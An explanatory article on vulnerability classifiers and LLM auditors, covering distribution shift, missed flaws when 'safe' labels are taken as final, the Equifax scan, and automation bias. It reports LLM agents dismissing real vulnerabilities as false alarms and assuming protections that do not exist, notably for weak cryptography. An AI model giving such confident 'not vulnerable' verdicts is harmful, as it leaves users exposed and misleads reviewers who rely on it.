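# Missed vulnerabilities when automated predictions are taken as final and classifiers meet unfamiliar code

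## What does a vulnerability classifier predict, and on what code can it be relied upon?

A vulnerability classifier is a trained model that takes a piece of source code, usually a single function, and outputs a score or label for whether the code is vulnerable. Researchers build these models because security specialists cannot read all the code in a large program. Developers now also ask large language models to audit code directly. Both practices can leave real flaws in place, especially when people treat a "safe" prediction as final or run a model on code unlike its training data.

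The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The program keeps an international catalogue of such flaws, each with an identifier, such as CVE-2020-8597, and a public record. Many training sets draw on the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, as NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) explains.

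The US non-profit MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, a distinction that OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* also draws. For example, Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, has its own CVE number, and its CWE type is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory outside the intended region.

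The function below has that weakness. It is a shortened version of an example in MITRE's *CWE-125*.

```c
/* before the fix */
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len)
        return array[index];
    return -1;
}

/* after the fix */
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index >= 0 && index < len)
        return array[index];
    return -1;
}
```

The unfixed version checks only the upper limit. An index of −5 passes, because −5 is less than any array length, and the program then reads memory before the start of the array. The fix adds one comparison that rejects negative indexes. Researchers call the two versions a patched pair and use such pairs to test whether a model recognises the flaw itself, because the two functions are otherwise nearly identical.

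Real fixes can be just as small. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reproduces part of the patch for CVE-2020-8597, a buffer overflow in the Linux program that manages point-to-point network connections. The old code protected a buffer with a check that triggered only if one length exceeded another by at least the buffer's size. An earlier line had already ruled that out, so the check never triggered. A reader has to relate two comparisons several lines apart to find the bug, because no suspicious keyword marks it.

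### Three kinds of tool

Rule-based static analysers examine code without running it. According to MITRE's entry on out-of-bounds reads, they usually build a model of how data and control flow through the program, then search for patterns that connect "sources", where input originates, with "sinks", where data reaches another component. People write these patterns by hand, so a team can check whether there is a rule for, say, negative array indices. If there isn't, the team knows the analyser will miss that kind of error.

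Developers build a fine-tuned classifier by taking a model that has already learned general regularities of code and training it further on functions labelled vulnerable or safe, rather than by writing rules. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) fine-tune CodeBERT, a fairly small model that turns code into numerical representations, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a large language model. They add a component to Qwen2.5-Coder that makes it output one of two classes instead of text, so it counts as a classifier here. Older classifiers read code as a plain sequence of tokens (names, operators, numbers) or as a graph whose edges trace the flow of data and control.

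An LLM auditor is a large language model asked to judge whether code is vulnerable, with or without tools. It can examine much more than one function. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists source code, bytecode, binaries and configuration files among the things such agents inspect. In *DREA* (2026), a planning agent forms hypotheses about possible flaws and directs a cheaper exploration agent to search the repository for evidence. *VulnAgent-R2* (Meng, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that can also compile the program and run tests. Meng, Wu and Wang go beyond the single function because many flaws depend on other files, build options or run-time checks. They present the system as an aid to prioritisation, not a replacement for manual review.

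Some tools mix these designs. RepoAudit, one of the systems in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), mainly uses a language model to extract the paths that data can take and then applies fixed logic to judge them.

### From code to action

Suppose a classifier receives the unfixed `get_value`. It converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers, and from that vector computes a score between 0 and 1. The score is an estimate of P(y | x), the probability of the label y given the code x. As Chakraborty and colleagues set out, training consists of finding the parameters θ that make the known labels as probable as possible:

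θ* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> ∏ p(y | x, θ)

The product runs over the labelled training examples. Code outside that set has no influence on the fit.

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on how its training data were labelled. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, collected commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed security issues. They labelled each changed function vulnerable in its old version and safe in its new one, and they labelled the unchanged functions in the same files safe. A function labelled safe is therefore either the fixed version or one that the fix left unchanged, and the label does not mean that anyone proved it free of flaws. A classifier trained on these labels predicts how likely this procedure would be to label a function vulnerable, which is much narrower than whether an attacker could exploit it.

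Suppose the score for `get_value` is 0.41. A threshold turns that score into a label. At 0.5 the function counts as safe, and at 0.4 it counts as vulnerable. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns that 0.5 is a poor choice when one kind of error is worse than the other or when one class is rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers who tune the threshold on their test data get results that the same system may not reach in use.

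The last step is acting on the label. A "vulnerable" label may block a change, open a ticket or put the function in a reviewer's queue. A "safe" label often triggers nothing, and the code ships without further checks. The prediction is then treated as final, and a score of 0.41 leads to the same outcome as a score of 0.02.

### Counting the errors

Each function falls into one of four groups, depending on its label and whether it is really vulnerable. The invented counts below describe 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. The base rate, the share of the examined code that is really vulnerable, is therefore 1%.

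| | Really vulnerable | Really safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled vulnerable | 80 true positives | 396 false positives | 476 |
| Labelled safe | 20 false negatives (misses) | 9,504 true negatives | 9,524 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, here 80 of 476, or about 17%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.28. The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that the model flags, here 396 of 9,900, or 4%.

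Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 96% in this example. That figure is nearly useless, because a program that labelled every function safe would reach 99% without finding any vulnerabilities. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy on imbalanced data.

Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so rankings can be compared across datasets. But Arp and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show that the curve can look excellent while precision is too low for practical use.

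### Four ways in which code becomes unfamiliar

The training distribution is the mix of projects, periods, languages and weakness types from which the training examples came. Chen and colleagues' dataset contains C and C++ functions from 797 projects, but the "linux" repository alone supplies 1,458 of the 7,514 vulnerability-fixing commits, nearly a fifth, and memory errors are the most frequent weaknesses.

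A distribution shift is a difference between this mix and the code that the model is used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it formally as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y). Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the shift can come from a change in either factor or both. P(x) describes which code turns up, and P(y | x) describes how likely a given piece of code is to be vulnerable. Four cases show how the two can change separately.

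When a team points the classifier at a new project, P(x) changes because the project has its own naming habits, helper functions and idioms. *CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) treats a change of programmer as a separate kind of shift, alongside changes of task, date, tokens and syntax. P(y | x) can change too, since x is usually one function without the surrounding code. For example, the unfixed version of `get_value` is a vulnerability in a project that passes it numbers straight from the network, but a weakness that no attacker can reach in a project where every caller rejects negative numbers beforehand.

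Over time, new libraries and programming interfaces appear, which again alters P(x). People also learn more about attacks, so the same code can be considered harmless one year and found exploitable the next, which changes its correct label. Researchers call this kind of shift over time "drift".

An unseen weakness type poses a harder problem. Ievtushenko and colleagues restricted their dataset to memory and resource errors. A classifier trained on such data has no examples from which to learn that, say, a password written into the source code is dangerous. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes the equivalent for malware, a new family that resembles harmless software in the features the classifier uses. The classifier mislabels this family even if the rest of the input mix stays the same. A vulnerability can also be unfamiliar when its CWE number appeared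 in the training data, because one weakness type covers many different mistakes and repairs.

The share of vulnerable code may also differ between the training data and the code being checked. Chakraborty and colleagues note that about 45% of the examples in one widely used dataset, drawn from FFmpeg and QEMU, are vulnerable, far more than in ordinary code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes the same mismatch for bugs in general. If only this share changes, and vulnerable and safe functions each look the same as before, Bayes' theorem gives the effect on P(y | x). For example, if a model trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions gives a function a score of 0.9, and that score is right for the training mix, the odds that the function is vulnerable are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, which is a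 probability of about 8%.

Precision drops in the same way. With the recall and false-positive rate in the table above, it would be 95% on a balanced test set but 17% at a base rate of 1%. Recall does not change with the base rate if the threshold is fixed, so a change in the share of vulnerable code does not by itself cause misses. Misses increase when a team finds that only about one in six alarms is a real flaw and raises the threshold to get fewer alarms.

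In practice these changes occur together, and Barbero and colleagues caution that it can be extremely difficult to say how much error each one causes. They follow other security researchers in calling all of them "concept drift". The distinction still matters to anyone who runs a classifier, because they can detect a change in P(x) by comparing new code with the training data, but can detect a change in P(y | x) alone only after somebody establishes the correct labels.

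### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally estimate a classifier's performance by withholding part of their labelled data, training on the rest and counting errors on the withheld part. This guards against simple memorisation, but it assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A random split makes that largely true, so functions from the same project, functions from the same year and repairs of the same pattern land on both sides. The resulting recall measures in-distribution performance, which is the share of vulnerabilities the model would flag in more code of the same mix. Adding more test functions from the same source will not show how the model does on code from outside the mix.

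To measure how well a classifier works on code unlike its training data, researchers have to withhold whole categories from training. Ievtushenko and colleagues withheld complete repositories, including krb5 and postgres, vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and groups of repairs that were unlike any in the training set even though their weakness type was familiar. Each pair in these groups tests one kind of unfamiliarity, and a randomly chosen group serves as the baseline. The amount of accuracy that models lose varies with the kind of shift, and the tests cover only the shifts that researchers thought to simulate.

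A team can therefore expect roughly the error rates of a classifier's held-out test, including its rate of missed vulnerabilities, only on code that resembles the training data in project, period, weakness type and base rate. For other code, the team has no measured error rate to rely on.

Taking predictions as final does more harm when the code is unfamiliar, because the model misses more vulnerabilities and no later check catches them. The number that escape both the model and a later check is V × (1 − recall) × (1 − c), where V is the number of vulnerable functions and c is the share of the model's misses that the check catches. With the table's 100 vulnerabilities, a recall of 80% and a check that catches half the misses, 10 escape. Without the check, 20 escape. If the check remains but recall falls to 40% on unfamiliar code, 30 escape. With both changes, 60 escape. These numbers are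 invented, but the formula applies generally. A later check can also show a team that recall has fallen, because it uncovers some of the model's misses. A team without one could keep quoting the 80% from its held-out test until an outside researcher or an attacker finds what the model missed.

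## What happens when a "not vulnerable" prediction is treated as final?

A "safe" label can end the scrutiny of code at several points in software development. One is the merge gate, an automated check that every change must pass before it joins the main code. The Chinese technology company Tencent runs its own rule-based analyser, BkCheck, on each commit as such a check. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of the company's developers and reviewers about what happens next. A developer inspects every alarm, and a different reviewer rechecks any that the developer judges false. A change that raises no alarm gets neither inspection.

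Automatic dismissal happens after an analyser has raised an alert. A language model or another filter judges the alert a false alarm, and nobody reads it. Developers can also dismiss a warning by hand with a suppression, an instruction to the analyser to ignore it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that 50.8% of suppressions no longer silence any warning, because the code has since changed, but may still hide a real vulnerability that appears later.

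A team may also use a classifier's scores to decide which code gets a manual audit. If auditors read only the highest-scoring modules, they will catch very few of the flaws the classifier missed, because those flaws received low scores. Auditors who picked modules at random would catch some of them by chance. Similarly, when someone reports a suspicious function, a developer may run the classifier on it and close the ticket because the score is below the threshold.

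### A label that is right 99.6% of the time

In a hypothetical codebase of 100,000 functions, 500 are vulnerable. A team uses a classifier with a false-positive rate of 5% and a measured recall of 0.80 on familiar code, but its recall is 0.30 on code unlike the training data. If the codebase is unfamiliar in this way, the classifier misses 350 vulnerabilities instead of 100. The team would notice little of the difference, because the number of flagged functions falls only from 5,375 to 5,125.

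| | Recall 0.80 | Recall 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 400 | 150 |
| Safe functions flagged | 4,975 | 4,975 |
| All functions flagged | 5,375 | 5,125 |
| Vulnerable functions missed | 100 | 350 |
| All functions labelled safe | 94,625 | 94,875 |
| Vulnerable share of those labelled safe | 0.11% | 0.37% |

The last row is V(1 − r) / [V(1 − r) + S(1 − f)], where V and S are the numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.

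At a recall of 0.30, the classifier misses 70% of the vulnerabilities, yet its "safe" label is right 99.63% of the time. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen functions labeled "safe" would find no vulnerabilities about 69% of the time. The label looks reliable mainly because vulnerabilities are rare. In this codebase, 99.5% of functions are safe, so even a perfect classifier could improve on that figure by only half a percentage point.

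The number of alerts hardly changes either. About 93% of the alerts at the higher recall are false alarms, and their number does not depend on recall. If the 100,000 functions pass through the classifier over a year, the drop in recall reduces alerts from about 103 a week to about 99, a difference that ordinary weekly variation would hide. The false-positive rate may also change on real unfamiliar code, so the number of alerts could rise even as recall falls sharply.

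These percentages apply to functions drawn from the whole codebase. A function in a ticket is more likely to be vulnerable, because somebody already had a reason to suspect it. If one in five such functions is vulnerable, 5% of those the classifier labels safe are vulnerable at a recall of 0.80, and about 16% at 0.30. A developer who closes tickets because "safe" labels are right 99.9% of the time is using the figure for the whole codebase.

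### Why the misses stay hidden

Reviewers read flagged code and record whether each alert was real. The team can calculate the classifier's precision from these records. Calculating recall also requires the number of vulnerable functions the classifier missed, which is unknown because nobody has read the unflagged code.

In the example, an attentive team would notice that reviewers confirmed 150 flaws instead of 400 and that precision dropped from 7.4% to 2.9%. But the team couldn't tell from the reviewed alerts whether the classifier was missing more flaws or developers had started to write safer code. If there were only about 188 vulnerable functions and recall stayed at 0.80, the classifier would also find 150 of them and raise about 5,140 alerts, close to the 5,125 in the table. It would then miss about 38 vulnerabilities rather than 350.

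Researchers face the same difficulty when they build test sets. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) calls the lack of reliable labels in security a chicken-and-egg problem. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that sort static-analysis alerts, takes its real vulnerabilities from CVE records. For false alarms, it uses the findings of a simple rule-based tool after some heuristic filtering, because separating true from false findings at scale would require solving the problem the benchmark poses. *SastBench* describes the resulting group as "mostly" false positives, so an agent that dismisses a genuine flaw in that group gets credit for a correct answer.

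Retraining can make missed vulnerabilities permanent. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a system that stores the alerts developers mark as false positives and later fine-tunes its filter on them. This adapts the filter to the project, and it will probably repeat fewer false alarms. But developers can only mark alerts they see, so they can't correct the filter when it hides an alert about a real vulnerability.

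If the unfixed `get_value`, which accepts negative indexes, scores 0.41 and that falls below the threshold, no reviewer reads it, so nobody labels it vulnerable. If the team then retrains only on reviewed code, the new training data contain no example of this mistake. Adding unflagged code and assuming it is safe is worse, because `get_value` enters the training set labeled "safe" and training pushes its score further down. At a recall of 0.30, 350 of the 500 vulnerable functions in the example would carry that wrong label.

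A test on the same records would not reveal the missed vulnerabilities. The records contain 150 known vulnerabilities, all of which the old classifier flagged, so a new classifier that copied its every decision would score 100% recall. Correcting this requires labels that do not depend on the classifier's flags, such as labels from vulnerabilities that outsiders disclose later or from a random sample of unflagged code.

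### Filters that dismiss real findings

Automatic dismissal is the easiest of these practices to study, because researchers can test a filter on alerts they already know to be true or false. Xiong and Zhang tested three agent frameworks, programs that let a language model open files and run commands over several steps. Their main test set was the OWASP Benchmark, which has 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a deliberate vulnerability and 1,325 without. Between them, four static analysers flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best combination, the SWE-agent framework running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6.3%.

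Xiong and Zhang then gave the same combination the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of them and called 314 false alarms, which is 22.25%. The losses were very uneven:

| Weakness type | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.41% |
| SQL injection | 1.10% |
| Command injection | 2.38% |
| Cookie without the "secure" flag | 50.00% |
| Trust-boundary violation | 77.11% |
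| Weak cryptography | 77.17% |
| Weak hashing | 84.50% |

In the top three rows, an attacker's input reaches a web page, a database query or a system command, and the agent can follow its path through the code. To recognise a weak hash function, the agent has to know which algorithms are no longer safe and what the program uses them for. According to Xiong and Zhang, the agent may treat such alerts as advice on good practice, or assume protections that do not exist. The four types at the bottom make up about 27% of the vulnerable programs but roughly nine in ten of the dismissals. The overall loss of 22% therefore depends on this benchmark's mix of vulnerability types. It could be far higher for a team whose alerts mostly concern cryptography, and close to zero for one that mostly deals with injection flaws.

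The programs in this benchmark are artificial, so Xiong and Zhang also used 50 alerts from real Java projects, 19 of which were real vulnerabilities. OpenHands, another of the frameworks, recognised 93.3% of the false alarms when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, but it dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. On Claude Sonnet 4, it dismissed only 2 of the 19 but failed to recognise about a third of the false alarms. The gap between the two results is wide, although the sample is small and one person labelled most of the alerts.

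A third test had much better results. Xiong and Zhang took 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, with fixes dated at least ten months after Claude Sonnet 4's known training cutoff. SWE-agent, running that model, recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of the 28 real findings. Given a single prompt based on an earlier tool, the same model dismissed 9 of the 28. So a filter that can search the repository can keep nearly all real findings, even in code newer than its training data. However, some of the alerts concerned matters such as unused variables, which an agent can check by looking for later uses. Newer models may do better than those of 2025, but a team can find out only by testing them on alerts it knows to be real.

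Du and colleagues tested filters on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software that reviewers had already checked. The alarms covered null-pointer, out-of-bounds and divide-by-zero errors, and 105 were real. The most accurate filter, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis to determine whether a program can reach the reported error. Depending on the model, it removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept 75–88% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues describe this recall as high, but it means losing 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs, all of which the analyser had already found. Such a filter can't raise recall, because it only removes alerts. If an analyser flags 90% of the vulnerabilities and the filter keeps 80% of those, together they find 72%.

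In the same study, LineVul, a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier that the researchers did not retrain on Tencent's code, labelled every alarm false. Its recall was 0.00, but its accuracy was 0.76 because 76% of the alarms were false. Du and colleagues suspect it did this because most functions in its training data are safe. GPT-4o with a basic prompt had a lower accuracy, 0.50, but kept two thirds of the real bugs.

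Some designs prevent technical faults from silently deleting real vulnerabilities. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter with a "fail-open" rule, which keeps the whole batch of alerts if the call to the language model fails, times out or returns output in the wrong format. The system still discards the alert for a real vulnerability if the model returns a well-formed answer that wrongly labels the code "not vulnerable".

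### The Equifax scan of March 2017

The breach at the US credit-reporting company Equifax shows what can happen when a check misses a flaw. The tool was a conventional scanner, which looks for signs of known flaws, and not a learned model. The case is therefore relevant to how organisations rely on negative results, but not to how often classifiers produce wrong ones.

On 8 March 2017 the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team warned of a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a widely used web application framework, that let attackers run commands on an affected server. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), which the congressional audit office based largely on information from Equifax, describes the company's response. Staff forwarded the warning to system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, and the warning did not reach the people responsible for patching the online portal where consumers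 dispute errors in their credit records. About a week after the warning, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan did not detect it on the portal.

The NAFCU Journal (2018), a trade magazine for credit unions, dates the scan to 15 March, citing testimony by former chief executive Richard Smith, and calls the scan the company's "fail-safe". It was meant to catch lapses like the one that had just happened with the mailing list. Five days earlier, on 10 March, unidentified individuals had scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw on the portal and confirmed that they could run commands there, according to GAO.

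The portal remained vulnerable. Starting on 13 May, attackers used it to extract personal data for about 76 days. Equifax noticed the intrusion on 29 July and took the portal offline the next day. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the committee's majority staff, puts the number of people affected at 148 million, nearly half the US population.

The failed scan explains only part of this. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for malicious activity, but it could not read encrypted traffic because a digital certificate had expired. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House report, as quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*, says it expired 19 months before the breach was discovered. Equifax had not separated its databases from one another, and one of them held unencrypted usernames and passwords,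 which the attackers used to reach 48 databases unrelated to the portal. Equifax also did not limit the number of queries, and the attackers ran about 9,000.

Signs of the attack appeared after an administrator replaced the expired certificate and the inspection of encrypted traffic resumed. This inspection did not rely on the March scan. Had it been working in May, the missed server might have cost Equifax far less.

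### When an imperfect filter is better than none

A filter that misses some flaws is arguably still better than no filter, because reviewers cannot read everything. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) describes a system that cut false positives from the static analyser Semgrep from 225 to 20 and average triage time by 91%. At Tencent, a single inspection takes about 10 minutes, and one scan can raise hundreds of alarms. Developers who face that many alarms may start to ignore them all.

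The reply is right when reviewers' time is the limit. If reviewers at Tencent had time for only 107 of the 433 alarms and chose them at random, they would find about 26 real bugs. With the open model DeepSeek-R1, LLM4PFA passes on about 107 alarms, and about 90 of them are real. Even the degraded classifier in the 100,000-function example helps. A reviewer who can read 2,000 functions would find 10 vulnerable ones by choosing at random and about 59 by choosing among the flagged functions. At the higher recall, choosing among the flagged functions would find 149.

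Tencent's reviewers, however, do read all the alarms, so making the filter's dismissals final would lose about 15 real bugs that people now find. Du and colleagues argue that the filter can replace at least one of the two rounds of manual review without compromising reliability. This is plausible only if the remaining round includes the alarms that the filter dismissed. Reading those roughly 326 alarms at 10 minutes each would take about 54 hours and find roughly one real bug every three and a half hours. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm the bugs could do.

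The same reasoning gives a rule for when to drop other checks. Suppose that before the team in the example bought the classifier, it relied on manual audits and testing that found 60% of the 500 vulnerabilities, leaving 200. If the team keeps these checks and they catch the same share of the vulnerabilities the classifier misses, 40 remain at a recall of 0.80 and 140 at 0.30, both fewer than before. If it drops them, 100 remain at a recall of 0.80, but 350 remain at 0.30, far more than the original 200. In general, replacing a check with the classifier leaves fewer vulnerabilities only while the classifier's recall is higher than the share of vulnerabilities the check finds. Without the check, the team may not notice when recall falls below that level.

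A second check also has to be independent of the first to be worth keeping. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that false assurances from a static analyser lowered LLM auditors' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, so a second reader who sees the first tool's "safe" verdict may add less than the formula implies.

Xiong and Zhang conclude that agents should support decisions about alerts and should not suppress them unconditionally, especially for high-risk types of weakness. Based on their numbers, if people had read every case of the four worst types and judged them correctly, the number of real vulnerabilities lost would have fallen from 314 to about 25. This would have meant reading a quarter of the benchmark. But those four types were chosen in hindsight, so a team with different code has to check some of its own filter's dismissals to learn which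 alerts people still need to read.

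## Do people and AI auditors defer to a tool's verdict?

A second check catches a classifier's misses only if the reviewer looks at code the classifier labelled safe. People often don't, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice.

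A reviewer who skips the unfixed `get_value` because the classifier did not flag it makes an omission error. If the classifier wrongly flags the fixed version and a developer adds another, unnecessary check, that is a commission error. An explicit but wrong message such as "no vulnerabilities found" can cause both, since a reviewer who accepts it follows bad advice and overlooks a flaw.

Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore the tool's alerts or stop using it, which human-factors researchers call disuse. Disuse also leaves vulnerabilities in place, but they are ones the tool found. A team can have both problems, ignoring many alerts while assuming that code without alerts is safe.

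### Evidence from medicine

The largest measured effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real product gives bad advice.

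Cancers in mammograms, like vulnerabilities in code, are rare, and people miss a high proportion of rare targets even without an aid (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments, readers missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when a detection aid failed. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a marked area attracts attention and people search the rest of the image less. In one of its experiments, an incorrect mark also made participants more likely to mistake a cancer they had found for a harmless mass. A code reviewer could similarly skip an unflagged function, or notice a missing check and decide that it doesn't matter.

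*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, and that people are least likely to catch the errors of a system that has generally been reliable. Both conditions apply to a classifier whose "safe" label is right more than 99% of the time simply because vulnerabilities are rare. Its users would have little reason to suspect it when they apply it to unfamiliar code.

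Among the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four negative results came from experts doing work that resembled their own, and the studies that found bias in such participants reported much weaker effects. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, also experts doing a familiar task, are an exception. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, calls the literature inconclusive on whether inexperience, workload and similar factors consistently contribute to the bias, and the evidence on time pressure equally ambiguous.

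Effort seems to affect deference too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants could correct a machine's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Disagreeing with a "safe" label on code takes a lot of extra work, because the reviewer has to find the flaw.

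### Reviewers who start from an automated review

The closest experiment on software is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 quality problems in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the starting reviews for the last group themselves but presented them as machine-generated.

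ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them submitted reviews containing a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers who had no help. They would have reached about 71% if they had searched the programs as thoroughly as the unaided group and ChatGPT's omissions had been no harder to find than the other problems. Instead, they found roughly one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed, so c, the share of misses the later check catches in the formula for escaped vulnerabilities, fell from about 0.5 to 0.14. This estimate is rough because it combines a mean with a median.

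When the developers started from ChatGPT's review, they spent at least as long on the task and added about 5 of the 12 issues in an average final review themselves. But they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. The 24 reviews that started from ChatGPT's covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for the 24 unaided reviews. A second reviewer who sees the same automated review is therefore likely to add less than one who doesn't. The developers were no more confident with the automated review than without it, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the narrower coverage.

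The planted problems included duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, but the experiment did not test security vulnerabilities specifically. It was also small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. A newer model would probably miss fewer problems, but reviewers would not necessarily get better at catching the ones it missed.

Experiments show that reviewers' expectations affect whether they detect vulnerabilities. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites a study in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability, but many found it once they knew that the change contained one. In *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022), asking some of the 150 participants to focus on security during a review made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further.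 A "safe" label could plausibly have the opposite effect by lowering reviewers' expectations, but neither experiment included one.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. They were judging code they had just written with the assistant's help, whereas the user of a vulnerability classifier judges a label on existing code. Overconfidence may well occur in both situations, but the size of the effect in one is weak evidence of its size in the other.

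### What practitioners say and what they do

Most practitioners say they check a tool's output. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries between March and May 2025. Of the 51 who had used AI tools to find, assess, fix or report vulnerabilities, 80% said the tools gave recommendations that still required human review. Another 14% said the tools mostly supplemented other methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6%, about three people, said they automated decisions with minimal oversight.

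These answers are self-reported. Kholoosi and colleagues recruited the respondents through a freelancing website and did not watch them work, and security professionals have an obvious reason to say they check findings. The checks they described varied widely. Some respondents reproduced the exploit before acting on a finding, while one said of a model's output, "if it makes sense to me, I trust it in some limited way". More importantly, reviewing every finding provides no check on the vulnerabilities that the tool misses.

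In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built DeepVulGuard, a Visual Studio Code extension in which a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier flags possibly vulnerable code and GPT-4 then filters and explains the alerts. They watched seventeen Microsoft developers run it on their own projects while saying aloud what they were thinking. The developers scanned 1.7 million lines of code and received 170 alerts.

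Many of the developers distrusted the tool, often with good reason. They considered only 18% of the 51 filtered alerts they gave direct feedback on useful. About half were false alarms caused by missing context. For example, the tool assumed that an attacker could control a web address that came from an internal database. Only 53% of the developers said they trusted the alerts, and 30% said they had lost trust in the tool because of frequent false alarms. This looks more like early disuse than automation bias. Other developers may be less critical, however, because over half of this group had experience building static-analysis tools.

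On a benchmark of known Python vulnerabilities, the same tool had 80% precision and 32% recall. Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the drop in precision partly to unfamiliar languages, since most participants worked in C# or TypeScript, which made up only 6% of the training data. The study did not measure whether recall also dropped, or examine whether developers treated files without alerts as safe.

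*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) analysed several months of work on three projects at the appliance maker Beko, where a GPT-4 tool commented on proposed changes and developers had to record how they dealt with each comment. Developers marked 73.8% of the comments as resolved, meaning that they had implemented the suggestion. Many of the suggestions may have been good, so the high rate alone is not evidence of automation bias. The average time to close a proposed change also rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, which does not suggest that people were approving changes without checking them. Like the Microsoft study, this one measured how people respond to a tool's comments, but not how carefully they read code on which the tool made no comment, which is where omission errors occur.

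### How LLM auditors treat a static analyser's notes

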